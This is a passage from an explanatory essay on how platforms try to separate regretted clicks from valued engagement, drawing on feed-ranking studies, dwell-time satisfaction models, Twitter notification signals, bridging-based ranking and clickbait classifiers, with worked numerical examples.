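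The disagreement was concentrated in politics, and it was modest even there. The researchers also compared two feeds, not each person's clicks with the same person's answers. The extension hid the tweets while it collected them, so nobody could click on them. An unwanted political tweet may have been one the user would have clicked and regretted, or one Twitter's model wrongly predicted they would click. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and the researchers looked at their feeds at only one point in time.

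*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compares feeds with people's general values instead of their opinions of individual posts. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American users of X and asked them about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and achievement, from Schwartz's widely used psychological theory. A large language model labelled the values expressed in posts from accounts the participants followed, and the researchers checked which of these posts X promoted to its "For You" feed.

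They then measured how closely each person's ranking of the values matched the values in the feed, on a scale from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. The posts available from followed accounts matched people's values moderately well, at 0.30. For the values that X's feed ranking amplified, the score was −0.15, so X tended to promote posts expressing values that its users ranked lower. The score was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. A second study found −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. People of both parties thought the feed matched their values more closely than it did.

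Replies may explain part of this. The posts that participants liked or reposted generally matched their values, with averages between 0.22 and 0.41, but the posts they replied to hardly did, at 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats. Since X gave predicted replies a heavy weight, it may have shown Democrats who argued with posts they disagreed with more of those posts, which they then argued with too. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The individual data cover 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, and only 6.8% of engagements were replies, which would be about 65. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

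People may also be glad they replied to a post whose values they reject. The negative correlation is therefore a reason to examine replies more closely, but a platform can't infer from it how many were bad clicks.

The partisan difference also appears in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), which compares X's "For You" feed with its chronological one. The "For You" feed contained 80.3% more toxic content for left-leaning users, while the difference for right-leaning users was −4.0%, too small to distinguish from zero. The audit doesn't establish whether replies caused this difference.

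X may since have fixed part of the problem. On 18 August 2026, Nikita Bier, its former head of product, responded to Epstein and colleagues' findings by writing, "This is no longer true." According to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, he said the company had known that angry replies led people to see more ragebait, and that the reply predictor had been the largest cause. In July, X had given the predictor a fifteenfold boost for posts by friends, and he said ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. Engadget's writer doubted this, based on their own feed.

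Both Bier and Epstein could be right, because the study's data are almost two years older than the change. But Bier worked on the product, and he has no published measurement to support his figure. X's fix didn't require working out which replies were angry. X assumed that a reply to a friend is more likely to be conversation than confrontation, and telling Ana from Ben requires an assumption of the same kind. X's assumption will sometimes be wrong, since friends quarrel and strangers help each other.

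### Asking people what the feed should contain

Platforms can also ask users what they want from the feed as a whole. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a system that re-ranks a person's X feed by how that person prioritises Schwartz's values. A language model labels the values in each post, and the user's priorities determine how much each label raises or lowers the post. In a first experiment, the researchers took 141 people's priorities from a questionnaire. In a second, 250 participants used controls to set their own priorities and watched the feed change.

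In both experiments, participants saw the new feed beside the original, without being told which was which, and could tell which one followed their values. They became less able to do this as they combined more values, though the decline eventually levelled off. Across 188 re-ranked feeds, the new order was almost unrelated to X's, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.06, where 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse and 0 no relationship.

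A randomly shuffled feed would also score close to 0, so the figure is informative only because participants could recognise their values in the result. Even then, someone could correctly pick out the feed that promotes humility and learning but not want to use it because it soon bores them.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 in depth. The participants said they wanted high-quality news, but on a mock social media feed they often engaged with posts from sources that the ratings service NewsGuard considers unreliable. They blamed the difference on feeds that put engagement before quality.

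Each participant then curated a news feed for an invented person. The researchers chose this task so that participants would be less tempted to give answers that made themselves look good. Participants favoured accuracy and diversity, balanced them against entertainment and relevance, and took the invented person's social circumstances into account. They found the resulting feeds more satisfying and higher in quality than a comparison feed that maximised engagement.

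The study can't show how common such a gap is, because the researchers deliberately excluded four people who didn't have one. They treated the gap's existence as established and wanted to learn how people understand it. The exclusion suits that purpose, but it also removed the people most likely to say that their clicks were fine. Choosing news for somebody else is also more like being an editor or a parent than casually choosing what to read oneself.

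### Whether the considered answer is the truer one

These studies mostly treat considered judgement as the standard and examine how far behaviour departs from it. Kleinberg and colleagues adopt this standard by definition, since they count only system 2's utility. There are good reasons to question the standard.

People may state ideals they don't hold. Someone who says they want careful reporting on foreign policy may be describing who they would like to be, or how they would like the researcher to see them. A feed built on that answer would fill with articles they scroll past. Milli and colleagues note that economists often give priority to revealed preferences, the preferences that people's choices imply. One reason is that what people say may not predict what they do, and another is that they may adapt their answers to what the questioner seems to want.

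People may also undervalue rest and amusement. A nurse who watches silly videos after a night shift might rate every one of them a waste of time and still be right to watch them. The outside option in Kleinberg and colleagues' model shows how large this mistake can be. In the third row of the table, a session of seven items is worth 0.5 if the user would otherwise have done something worth 1 per item, such as reading a good novel, but 4 if they would have watched dull television worth 0.5 per item. A user who would have watched television but compares the session with reading the novel will undervalue it and may regret it.

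People can be unkind in their considered preferences, too. Milli and colleagues took the roughly twenty tweets that each person had rated and built a feed from the ten they said they most wanted. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets from the reader's opponents, and the drop in hostility came from showing fewer attacks on the reader's own side. The share of political tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile one, the feed became much less hostile without becoming more one-sided. However, this tie-breaking rule adds the researchers' judgement to the users' own.

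The pool of tweets was small, and Twitter's ranking had selected about half of it, so people may have had few civil opponents to choose from. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by engagement showed people more posts by members of their own race or religion than ranking by stated preference did. People may favour their own group partly on impulse in one setting and deliberately in another. A filter that removed only impulsive clicks would not remove the deliberate favouritism.

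Critics of engagement sometimes underrate the case for trusting behaviour. Users give up time to click and watch, whereas answering a survey question takes almost no effort. Behaviour can reveal tastes that people would be embarrassed to admit, and behavioural data includes people who would never answer a survey. Relying on behaviour also limits how far designers can impose their own tastes on everyone else. In the Twitter audit, users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall. These arguments are weakest when acting takes almost no thought, as when videos play automatically one after another and the user just keeps watching.

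Some behaviour is also more considered than some survey answers. People usually give some thought to which accounts they follow, and Epstein and colleagues found that posts from these accounts matched users' values much better than the posts X promoted. Someone who taps a survey button to make the survey go away has hardly thought about the answer. It therefore makes more sense to ask how a person made a choice than whether they expressed it in words or clicks.

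A platform could let people choose next week's feed and then see whether they keep it after trying it. If Ben asks for fewer of the posts he clicks on and is still content with the change a month later, that is good evidence that the clicks were bad. The nurse might ask for documentaries and go back to silly videos on the second night. But Ben might also switch back late one evening when he is tired, and the log would not show whether he had discovered what he really liked or had given in again.

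## Judging a click by what the user does next

Ana's log matched Ben's because the platform recorded only which posts they saw and clicked. Most platforms also record what users do after they click. If Ben left each post after four seconds while Ana read hers to the end and saved a few, the platform could tell them apart without asking them.

The platform still has to guess why people do what they do after a click. The table gives the usual guess for six signals, with ordinary cases where that guess is wrong.

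| Signal | What the platform logs | Usual inference | When it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwell time | Seconds between opening an item and the next action | A long stay means satisfaction | The user hunts for a fact that isn't there, or leaves the phone open on a table |
| Quick return | The user is back at the results page within seconds | The page failed | The page gave the right answer in its first line |
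| Completion | Share of a video the user played | The video held their interest | The video lasts six seconds, or the user waits to the end for something the title promised |
| Saving or following | A tap on "save" or "follow" | The user wants this again | The user follows a politician they can't stand, to keep an eye on them |
| Hiding | The user removes one item | The user dislikes it | The user has already read it |
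| "Not interested" | The user asks for less of something | The user dislikes the topic | The user likes the topic but not this author |

Dwell time can mislead in both directions. Someone checking when a pharmacy closes may need only three seconds on its site, while someone who spends four minutes there may be unable to find the closing time. A rule that counts a click as good when the visit lasts longer than some cut-off will misjudge at least one of these visits, and any cut-off between three seconds and four minutes will misjudge both.

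Measured dwell time can be wrong. Search engines often can't see what happens on other people's pages, so they measure dwell time as the gap between one click and the user's next click or search. If someone opens a recipe, cooks dinner and searches for something else 40 minutes later, the log contains a 40-minute visit. An app can check whether the page is still on the screen, but not whether anybody is looking at it.

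### The 30-second rule

For years, search researchers commonly counted a click as satisfied if the user stayed on the page for at least 30 seconds. The rule goes back to a 2005 paper by Fox, Karnawat and colleagues, *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search*, which tested whether people's behaviour while searching was related to their reported satisfaction. They collected satisfaction ratings through a browser plug-in during real searches and found a strong correlation. A fixed cut-off made this finding easy to use, because a search engine could apply it to every click without asking users for ratings.

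In February 2014, Kim, Hassan and colleagues presented *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction*, which challenged using one cut-off for every page. They gave two examples from the logs of a large search engine that the 30-second rule misclassifies. One user searched for "abdominal aortic aneurysm" and spent 55 seconds on a page that was hard to read, but the researchers' judges rated the click as dissatisfied. Another user wanted to know what to serve with chicken parm and spent only 19 seconds on an easy page, and that click was rated as satisfied.

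Kim and colleagues compared each visit with visits to similar pages instead of using the cut-off. This required many labelled clicks, so they labelled 104,000 from the logs with a rough rule of their own. A click was dissatisfied if the user reworded the search afterwards, and satisfied otherwise. They grouped the clicks by the topic of the query and page, the type of query and the page's reading level. For each group, they fitted one curve to the dwell times of satisfied clicks and another to those of dissatisfied clicks. They kept the 213 groups where the curves fitted well enough.

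A visit had to last about 160 seconds on easy pages, and more than 200 seconds on difficult ones, before its length was more typical of satisfied clicks than of dissatisfied ones. Dissatisfied users also stayed longer on difficult pages, most often for a little over 50 seconds, presumably because it takes time to find out that a difficult page doesn't contain the answer.

These figures don't mean that the rule should have been 160 seconds instead of 30, because the researchers had chosen equal numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied clicks. Satisfied clicks are far more common in ordinary use, so a shorter visit may still have been a success. Their labelling rule also has exceptions, since a dissatisfied user may give up without rewording the search, and a satisfied user may add a word to learn more.

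The researchers tested their method on 3,204 other clicks that human judges had rated. The judges rated half of the clicks as satisfied, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Evidence given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dwell time alone | 56.8% |
| Dwell time, compared with the curves for similar clicks | 70.0% |
| Query and page features, without dwell time | 73.7% |
| Query and page features, plus dwell time | 74.2% |
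| Query and page features, plus the comparison with the curves | 80.9% |

Dwell time alone is barely better than chance, and adding the raw number of seconds to the classifier's information about the query and page made no significant difference. Dwell time became useful once the classifier could compare it with what was normal for that kind of page. Even that improvement probably overstates how much the user's behaviour contributed, because five of the eleven measures that the researchers took from the dwell-time curves describe only the typical times for such a page and query, and would be the same however long the user stayed.

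Accuracy on a half-and-half sample is also a poor guide to how such a classifier would work on real traffic. Before the sample was balanced, the judges had rated 82.8% of clicks as satisfied, which means 828 satisfied and 172 dissatisfied clicks in every 1,000. The best classifier in the table found 82% of the dissatisfied clicks, which would be about 142, but wrongly flagged 20% of the satisfied ones, about 170. Fewer than half of the clicks it flagged as bad would be bad. It would classify 80% of the clicks correctly, less than the 82.8% achieved by calling every click satisfied.

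The judges saw each query, the queries before and after it, and the page, but they were not the people who had searched. They could judge whether the page was likely to answer the query, but not whether the user found the answer there. Someone scrolling through a feed hasn't typed in what they want, so a judge or classifier has nothing comparable to a query to check the item against.

### Google's click categories and YouTube's watch time

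In March 2024, a bot accidentally published internal documentation for Google's search systems on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the press reported it in May. The documents list 14,014 attributes, including "goodClicks", "badClicks" and "lastLongestClicks". They also mention NavBoost, a system that uses clicks to adjust search rankings. Pandu Nayak, a Google vice-president, had already testified in the United States' antitrust case against the company that NavBoost had used click data since about 2005, although Google representatives had for years denied or played down the use of clicks in ranking.

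Google confirmed that the documents were genuine and warned against drawing conclusions from incomplete or outdated information. The attribute names suggest that Google distinguished clicks by what the user did next. "LastLongestClicks", for example, sounds like a count of searches that ended with the user settling on one result. But the documents don't contain weights or show which attributes Google was still using. They are evidence that Google had a category for bad clicks by 2024, but they don't show how well it could recognise them or what it does now.

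YouTube publicly made a similar change. Until 2012, it ranked videos to maximise clicks, then switched to a combination of clicks and watch time. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the company reported that clicks fell in the short term but retention rose in the long term. This would be expected if misleading thumbnails had led people to click on videos and leave within seconds.

Watch time favours long videos. If one video explains how to reset a router in 40 seconds and another takes ten minutes to reach the same instructions, the slower video gets up to fifteen times as much watch time from each person it helps. Measuring the share of each video that people watch would instead favour very short videos. A platform can compare each video with others of the same length, much as Kim and colleagues compared pages with similar pages, but then a padded ten-minute video only has to do better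 than other ten-minute videos.

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that most ranking models still learn from signals such as clicks and watch time, which the researchers consider noisy and biased proxies for satisfaction. Most of them work at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. They asked some viewers, "Are you satisfied with this video?", and compared each viewer's behaviour on that video with that viewer's average. Satisfied viewers were more engaged than usual, and dissatisfied viewers were less engaged. Behaviour after the click therefore contains information about satisfaction, at least on average.

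That comparison leaves out the easiest cases, since the question appeared only after someone had watched for seven seconds or half the video. It also doesn't show that behaviour is a reliable guide to whether any one viewer was satisfied, because the averages could differ even if many satisfied people watched no longer than usual.

### Rare but deliberate actions

Participants in the workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper generally agreed that actions requiring more effort or intention were better signs of long-term retention. They ranked a long comment above a short one, and a repost with added text above a bare repost. They also highlighted bookmarking an item, following its author and registering for an event. X gives heavy weight to copying a link, which fits this pattern.

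The effort a user makes after a click is a reasonable measure of how much they care about the item, because people rarely go to trouble over something that means nothing to them. But it doesn't show whether they are glad to have seen it, since an angry reply can take longer to write than a friendly one.

Hiding an item and tapping "not interested" are more direct signals, but most people never do either. A Facebook analysis from 2022 found that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Design greatly affects how often people use such controls. One platform increased use of its controls as much as tenfold, and platforms have tried techniques such as showing the control on every item. Defaults matter even more. When Meta let people choose to hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the numbers by default, 35% left them hidden. Low use of a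 control is therefore weak evidence that few people want what it does.

Suppose that 10,000 people see a post, 2,000 dislike it and 1% of those press "not interested". The platform gets 20 complaints, which is enough to notice a problem. A post seen by only 100 people would get 0.2 complaints on average at the same rate of dislike, so a lack of complaints about a new post is little evidence that people like it. A platform can instead train a model to predict which users would complain about which posts, as Facebook did in a test with a model that predicted dislikes.

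Workshop participants reported that these sparse signals can be as useful as likes and comments for predicting an item's quality or how people will answer a survey about it. But they are also easy to abuse. A 2019 study of Twitter found users reporting and dismissing posts to help their own accounts or causes. Some platforms respond by capping the effect of such actions or by giving each user a trust score. LinkedIn uses reports to decide which posts its human reviewers see first. This is a good use of them, because a malicious report then wastes some of a reviewer's time instead of burying the post.

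### Estimating value from many behaviours

A platform with a dozen imperfect signals has to decide how much weight to give each one. It can set the weights by hand, as in the formula for X's feed, or it can treat value as an unobserved cause of everything the user does and estimate it from those actions. Wang, Song and colleagues (2014) took a similar approach to search in *Modeling Action-level Satisfaction for Search Task Satisfaction Prediction*, treating a searcher's satisfaction with each query or click as a hidden variable that affects what the searcher does next.

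Milli and colleagues applied a five-step method of this kind to three days of Twitter notifications, such as alerts that several friends had liked a tweet.

1. Assume that the user either values a notification or doesn't, and that nobody can observe which. The researchers assumed that half of all notifications had value. A different share would change the estimates but not the order in which they rank behaviours.
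2. Draw a diagram of what influences what. A user has to open a notification before replying to the tweet, for example, and value affects every action except looking at the notifications tab, which people do for many reasons.
3. Choose one trusted behaviour as an anchor. The researchers chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value.
4. Estimate how often people click on notifications they don't value. Twitter had sent some notifications at random, and the researchers assumed that none of these had value.
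5. Work out how likely value is after each of the other behaviours, using how often people who did those things also pressed "See less often".

In an invented example of how the last three steps fit together, people value 500 of 1,000 notifications. They click on 300 and press "See less often" on 36 of those. They also press it on 14 that they didn't click, for a total of 50. Since all 50 presses must be on unvalued notifications, people press the button on 10% of the notifications they don't value. But they press it on 12% of the notifications they click. If the 10% rate also applied to unvalued notifications that people click, 120% of the clicked notifications would have no value, which is impossible.

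The mistake is ignoring that people habitually open notifications before dismissing them. Suppose people click on 24% of the random notifications. By the assumption in step 4, they would also click on 24% of the 500 notifications they don't value, or 120. The other 180 of the 300 clicks would be on notifications they value, so a clicked notification would have a 60% chance of being valued. People would then press "See less often" on 36 of the 120 notifications they clicked but didn't value, or 30%.

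We can use this rate to estimate how likely a clicked notification is to have had value if the person replied to it. Suppose people replied to 50 of the clicked notifications and pressed "See less often" on 3 of those. If those 3 are 30% of the unvalued notifications in the group, then 10 of the 50 had no value and 40 did, which is an 80% chance of value.

The table shows how much Milli and colleagues' estimates of the probability of value after four behaviours depend on the diagram. The simplest diagram relates the behaviours only through value. The middle one adds necessary sequences, such as opening before replying, and the full one also allows for people opening notifications before dismissing them.

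| Behaviour | Simplest version | With necessary sequences | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | −1.19 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Reply | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Retweet | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Staying over 20 seconds | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.99 |

Some values in the first column are negative, so they can't be probabilities. The middle column has no impossible values, but a click still counts as a bad sign. The full version is more sensible, and unlike fixed weights, it can change how much one signal counts depending on another. For example, a long stay in the app was stronger evidence of value if the notification had brought the user there (0.91) than if they were already in the app (0.64).

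The estimates are still only as accurate as the anchor. In the invented example, suppose that people who reply angrily feel they have already complained, and so press "See less often" on only 10% of the notifications they don't value instead of 30%. The 3 presses would then imply 30 unvalued notifications among the 50 replies, and the chance of value would be 40% instead of 80%. The log is the same in both cases and, unlike the −1.19, neither estimate looks wrong, so the platform would have to ask people about their replies to detect the error.

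The figure for long stays may suffer from the same problem. Someone who has put down their phone with a tweet on the screen isn't pressing "See less often", so idle time can look like satisfaction. If many people used the button against political opponents, whether or not the tweets were informative, the model would treat agreement as value. If people pressed it just as often on notifications they valued as on ones they didn't, the equations would have no unique solution. The method spares designers from setting a dozen weights by hand, but the other estimates are unreliable unless the designers are right about one behaviour and about the random notifications.

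### Training on fewer suspect clicks

A platform can also try to clean its training data without an anchor or any other label for bad clicks. One method, which Wenjie Wang and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses the model's error on each click during training. This error, called the loss, is higher when the model gave the click a lower probability. A common formula is −ln(p), where p is that probability. Models tend to learn common patterns before unusual ones, so a click that still has a high loss after some training may be an accident or a mistake. The method drops such clicks or gives them less weight.

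However, unusual tastes also produce unexpected clicks. Suppose a log contains 900 clicks by football fans on football, 50 clicks by chess fans on chess and 50 accidental taps. Early in training, the model assigns each football click a probability of 60% and every other click 5%. The loss is 0.51 for a football click and 3.0 for a chess click or an accident. If the platform drops the 10% of clicks with the highest loss, it removes every accident and every chess click. The model then has no chess clicks from which to learn to recommend chess, so chess fans get fewer chances to click on it, and chess clicks look even more like errors in the next log.

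Reducing the weight is gentler but has the same bias. If each click counts in proportion to its predicted probability, a chess click counts one-twelfth as much as a football click. The platform could protect chess fans by looking for repetition, since accidental clicks are scattered while a fan keeps coming back to the same subject. That wouldn't help someone who has just joined or just discovered chess.

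The method also tends to miss successful clickbait. Dropping high-loss clicks makes sense against random noise, but a headline that fools many people produces clicks that are easy to predict and so have low loss. In the example of the two council meeting posts, the model gave the misleading headline a 20% chance of a click and the honest one 8%. A click on the misleading headline therefore has a loss of 1.6 and a click on the honest one 2.5, so the platform would discard the click on the honest post first.

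*Clicks Can Be Cheating*, also from 2021, addresses this problem by estimating the click rate the headline would get on its own and subtracting it. The model uses both the features a user sees before clicking, such as the headline and thumbnail, and the content behind them. To rank an item, the platform takes the model's normal prediction and subtracts its prediction for the same headline with average content. Suppose that with average content, the misleading headline would get a click rate of 17% instead of 20%, and the honest one 4% instead of 8%. The misleading post then scores 3 points and the honest post 4, so the honest post ranks first.

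This is better suited to clickbait, but the remaining 3 or 4 points are hard to interpret. People decide whether to click before they see the content, so the content can't have persuaded them. The content may still help predict the click because articles on a given subject attract certain people, or because readers remember what a publisher usually delivers. The subtraction can also penalize good headlines. The headline "Free flu jabs at the library on Saturday" contains nearly everything in the article, so most of the article's appeal is in the headline.

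It is also hard to measure whether either method works. Researchers normally test a recommender on how well it predicts held-back clicks, but if some of those clicks are bad, a model that learned to predict clicks on clickbait will score well. They can instead limit the test to clicks that the user followed with a like, a high rating or a long visit. This is fairer, but the doubts about likes, ratings and visit length still apply, and the test leaves out people who enjoyed an item without giving any of these signals.

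### Agreement among people who usually disagree

Who engages with an item can be as informative as how they engage. People like posts partly for their quality and partly because they agree with them. A like from someone on the other side of an argument is less likely to reflect agreement, so it is better evidence of quality.

For example, suppose readers like 20% of the posts from their own political side, whether the posts are good or poor. They like 10% of good posts and 2% of poor ones from the other side. Likes from the author's own side are then no evidence of quality, however many there are. A like from the other side is five times as likely if the post is good, so two such likes multiply the odds that the post is good by 25, provided the two people decided independently.

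Ranking systems that reward this pattern are often called "bridging-based". The public evidence for them is encouraging but limited. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook study from 2020, which found that comments with engagement from a politically diverse audience tended to be much higher quality than those that appealed to one side. The signs of quality included more helpful and respectful language and less engagement with bullying. Twitter used a similar idea in Birdwatch, now called Community Notes, where users write and rate short corrections to misleading tweets. It favours notes that appeal to people on both sides of the disagreement over a tweet. In 2022, Twitter's researchers found that people rated these notes as more helpful and that the notes corrected false information better.

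Birdwatch users judge notes, which takes more care than clicking on a post, so Birdwatch's success may not carry over to ordinary engagement, especially clicks. Drivers and cyclists might both click on a misleading headline such as "Council to ban cars from town centre", drivers in alarm and cyclists in hope. Clicks from a diverse group of users suggest only that a headline has wide appeal. For evidence of quality, a platform needs likes, saves or other signals closer to approval from a diverse group.

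It also must not treat a lack of diverse approval as a fault. The chess fans' favourite posts may never attract anybody else, and a careful argument for an unpopular position may get few likes from the other side, while nearly everyone can like a picture of a puppy. Diverse approval is therefore most useful for comparing posts that compete for the same divided audience, such as comments under a political news story.

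Platforms can treat complaints the same way. When Facebook combined negative reactions from diverse groups of users for each account that posted, it identified low-quality content well enough to shift survey measures such as "is this high quality" by more than 2% against a control group. A campaign to bury a rival's posts will usually draw its complaints from one side, so a platform that gives more weight to complaints from both sides is harder to manipulate. But the platform must know which users usually disagree with each other, and it can't tell this for a new account with no history.

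## Classifiers that read the content

A content classifier can process a post's text and pictures as soon as someone uploads it, before the post has any long visits, likes or complaints. Platforms therefore use these classifiers to catch clickbait before it spreads far.

Building a clickbait classifier takes six steps. A team collects posts, writes a guideline that defines clickbait, has several people label each post, merges their labels into one, trains a model to predict the merged labels, and picks the score above which the model flags a post. Mistakes in the first four steps don't show up in the model's test results, because the team uses the same labels to test it.

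### Facebook's phrase filter

In 2016, Facebook added a content classifier to a system that already demoted posts people clicked and quickly left. The company's announcement, *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (Peysakhovich and Hendrix), describes two tests that its reviewers applied to headlines. They checked whether a headline withheld information needed to understand what the article was about, as in "You'll Never Believe Who Tripped and Fell on the Red Carpet…". They also checked whether it exaggerated and so created misleading expectations, as in "Apples Are Actually Bad For You?!", when apples are bad only for people who eat too many.

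The team categorised tens of thousands of headlines and checked each other's work. Facebook then built a system that looked for phrases common in the clickbait headlines and uncommon in the rest, much as an email spam filter does. If "you'll never believe" appears in 200 of 10,000 clickbait headlines and in 4 of 10,000 others, it is 50 times as common in clickbait. If one headline in ten is clickbait, the odds that a headline with this phrase is clickbait rise from 1:9 to 50:9, a probability of about 85%. But the phrase appears in only 2% of clickbait headlines, so the system needs many phrases.

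Facebook demoted links from Pages and web domains that consistently posted clickbait, and said it would lift the demotion if they stopped. Judging a whole Page makes up for a classifier's mistakes on single headlines. If a filter flags 60% of clickbait headlines and 5% of others, a Page with 100 honest headlines gets about 5 flags, while a Page with 50 honest headlines and 50 clickbait ones gets about 33, so the two are easy to tell apart. But demoting the second Page also demotes its 50 honest headlines.

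Digital Trends' *Facebook steps up its fight to eradicate clickbait from your feed* objected that Facebook was "judging a book by its cover", since the article behind a teasing headline may be good. This is a fair objection to the test for withheld information, which the article about polio in Africa would probably fail. The writer found the test for exaggeration harder to argue with, but whether a headline exaggerates depends on the article, and the system looked only for phrases in headlines. For example, "Council to ban cars from town centre" contains no suspicious phrase, and it would be a good headline if the council were planning a ban.

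### How researchers built the standard dataset

Facebook didn't publish its labelled headlines. The best-documented public dataset is the Webis Clickbait Corpus 2017, which *Crowdsourcing a Large Corpus of Clickbait on Twitter* (Potthast, Gollub and colleagues, 2018) describes.

They recorded 459,541 tweets by 27 of the most retweeted English-language news publishers over five months. Their previous dataset had covered only one week and therefore few topics, and a model trained on it may learn to recognise those topics instead of clickbait. They therefore sampled from the whole five months, taking at most ten tweets per publisher per day, which left 38,517 tweets.

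The guideline quoted everyday definitions of clickbait and gave four examples. In early trials, workers often labelled gossip as clickbait, so the researchers added a warning not to confuse clickbait with irrelevance. They also told workers to look carefully at the pictures, because a picture can include information missing from the text.

Five workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, rated each tweet as not, slightly, considerably or heavily clickbaiting. They earned one cent per tweet. To catch careless workers, the researchers included in every batch of ten one clickbait tweet and one non-clickbait tweet on which earlier raters had all agreed. They rejected 35.9% of the annotations and had other workers redo them.

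Even so, agreement was low. Fleiss' kappa was 0.21 on the four-point scale, and 0.36 after the researchers combined the bottom two ratings into "not clickbait" and the top two into "clickbait". Trained experts had reached only 0.35 on the previous dataset, so cheap labour doesn't seem to explain the low agreement.

Workers can reach a large majority on most tweets and still have a kappa of 0.36. In the older dataset, ten workers answered yes or no for each tweet, and an average of 8.5 voted with the majority. At that rate, two randomly chosen workers agree about 75% of the time. But about a quarter of the tweets were clickbait, and two people who each guessed "clickbait" at random a quarter of the time would agree on 62.5% of tweets. The workers' 75% is about a third of the way from 62.5% to perfect agreement, which is close to the kappa of 0.36.

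### Easy datasets and hard ones

Researchers often report F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score equals 1 for a perfect classifier and is low if either precision or recall is low. The table compares four early English datasets: one by Agrawal, one by Chakraborty and colleagues, and the two Webis datasets.

| Dataset | Items | Raters per item | Kappa | Where the labels came from | F1 reported at the time |
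|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal, 2016 | 2,388 headlines | 3 | 0.84 | Reddit forums, then checked by raters | About 0.75 |
| Chakraborty, 2016 | 15,000 headlines | 3 | 0.79 | Publishers' reputations, then checked by raters | About 0.95 |
| Webis, 2016 | 2,992 tweets | 3 | 0.35 | Raters | About 0.75 |
| Webis, 2017 | 38,517 tweets | 5 | 0.36 | Raters | 0.68 |

The high agreement in the first two rows is misleading. Chakraborty and colleagues took their clickbait from publishers known for it and their other headlines from reputable ones, and Agrawal took headlines that Reddit users had already sorted. Agrawal acknowledged that this was why his raters agreed so well. Mordecki and colleagues add that models can get nearly perfect results on some influential datasets by learning differences that have nothing to do with clickbait. If all the clickbait came from an American website and everything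 else from a British newspaper, a model could do well by checking for British spellings such as "colour".

The last row comes from a competition described in *The Clickbait Challenge 2017* (Potthast and Hagen, 2018). Entrants trained their models on 19,538 of the tweets, and the organisers tested them on the remaining 18,979, which they kept private. The best of the 13 entries had a precision of 72% and a recall of 65%. *Fishing for Clickbaits in Social Images and Texts* (2017), which describes one entry, reports that the training data had 3.1 other posts for every clickbait post. At that ratio, 1,000 tweets would include about 244 clickbait ones. The winner would catch 159 of them, miss 85 and wrongly flag 62 other tweets.

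Its accuracy was 86%, but another entry had 76% accuracy while finding barely 1% of the clickbait. A third entry found 84% of the clickbait, but almost half of the items it flagged were not clickbait.

Classifiers that score well on one dataset can also disagree with each other. Molina, Sundar and colleagues (2021), in *Does Clickbait Actually Attract More Clicks?*, ran four detectors with high reported accuracy on 371 headlines, and all four agreed on only 47% of them. The two that agreed most often, at 78%, had both learned from labels made by people, while the other two had learned from labels based on the publisher. The researchers chose headlines with features typical of clickbait, such as lists and superlatives, so the detectors would probably agree more often on an ordinary feed, where more headlines are plain.

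The same researchers found in two experiments that headlines with these features attracted no more clicks than plain ones. The second experiment used different headlines for a single news story, so it is weak evidence about clickbait in general. The Czech company Seznam.cz, however, reports that titles its classifier scores as clickbait generally get more clicks in its own news feed. Still, a classifier trained to recognise a style may flag many headlines that didn't fool anyone.

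### Results from 2025 and 2026

Most recent detectors are based on language models. Researchers can use labelled headlines to train a language model further (fine-tuning) or to train a smaller classifier on the numbers the model uses to represent each headline. They can also prompt a large language model (LLM) with an instruction and perhaps a few examples.

*Click it or Leave it*, from February 2026, compares several of these methods on headlines without their articles.

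| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted without examples | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted with examples | 0.82 |
| Gemini-3 Flash, prompted with examples | 0.84 |
| Classifier using 15 "informativeness" measures | 0.82 |
| Classifier using OpenAI's numerical representation of the text | 0.86 |
| Classifier using both | 0.91 |

The informativeness measures mostly concern style, such as how often a headline uses "you", superlatives or exclamation marks. Adding them seems to help, but the combined classifier also used a shorter version of OpenAI's representation, so the measures may not account for the whole gain.

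The 0.91 isn't comparable with the 0.68 from 2017. The new test merges the challenge data with two older collections, at least one of which contains headlines from sites known for clickbait, such as BuzzFeed and Upworthy. The reported figures imply that about half of the test headlines were clickbait, and with that mix, 92% of the headlines the classifier flagged were clickbait. If it made errors at the same rates on a feed where one headline in 20 was clickbait, it would flag about 45 clickbait headlines and 72 others in every 1,000, so only 38% of its flags would be correct.

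The prompted models were cheap, and a stronger LLM might well do better. But the test shows that prompting a general model isn't always better than training a small classifier for the job.

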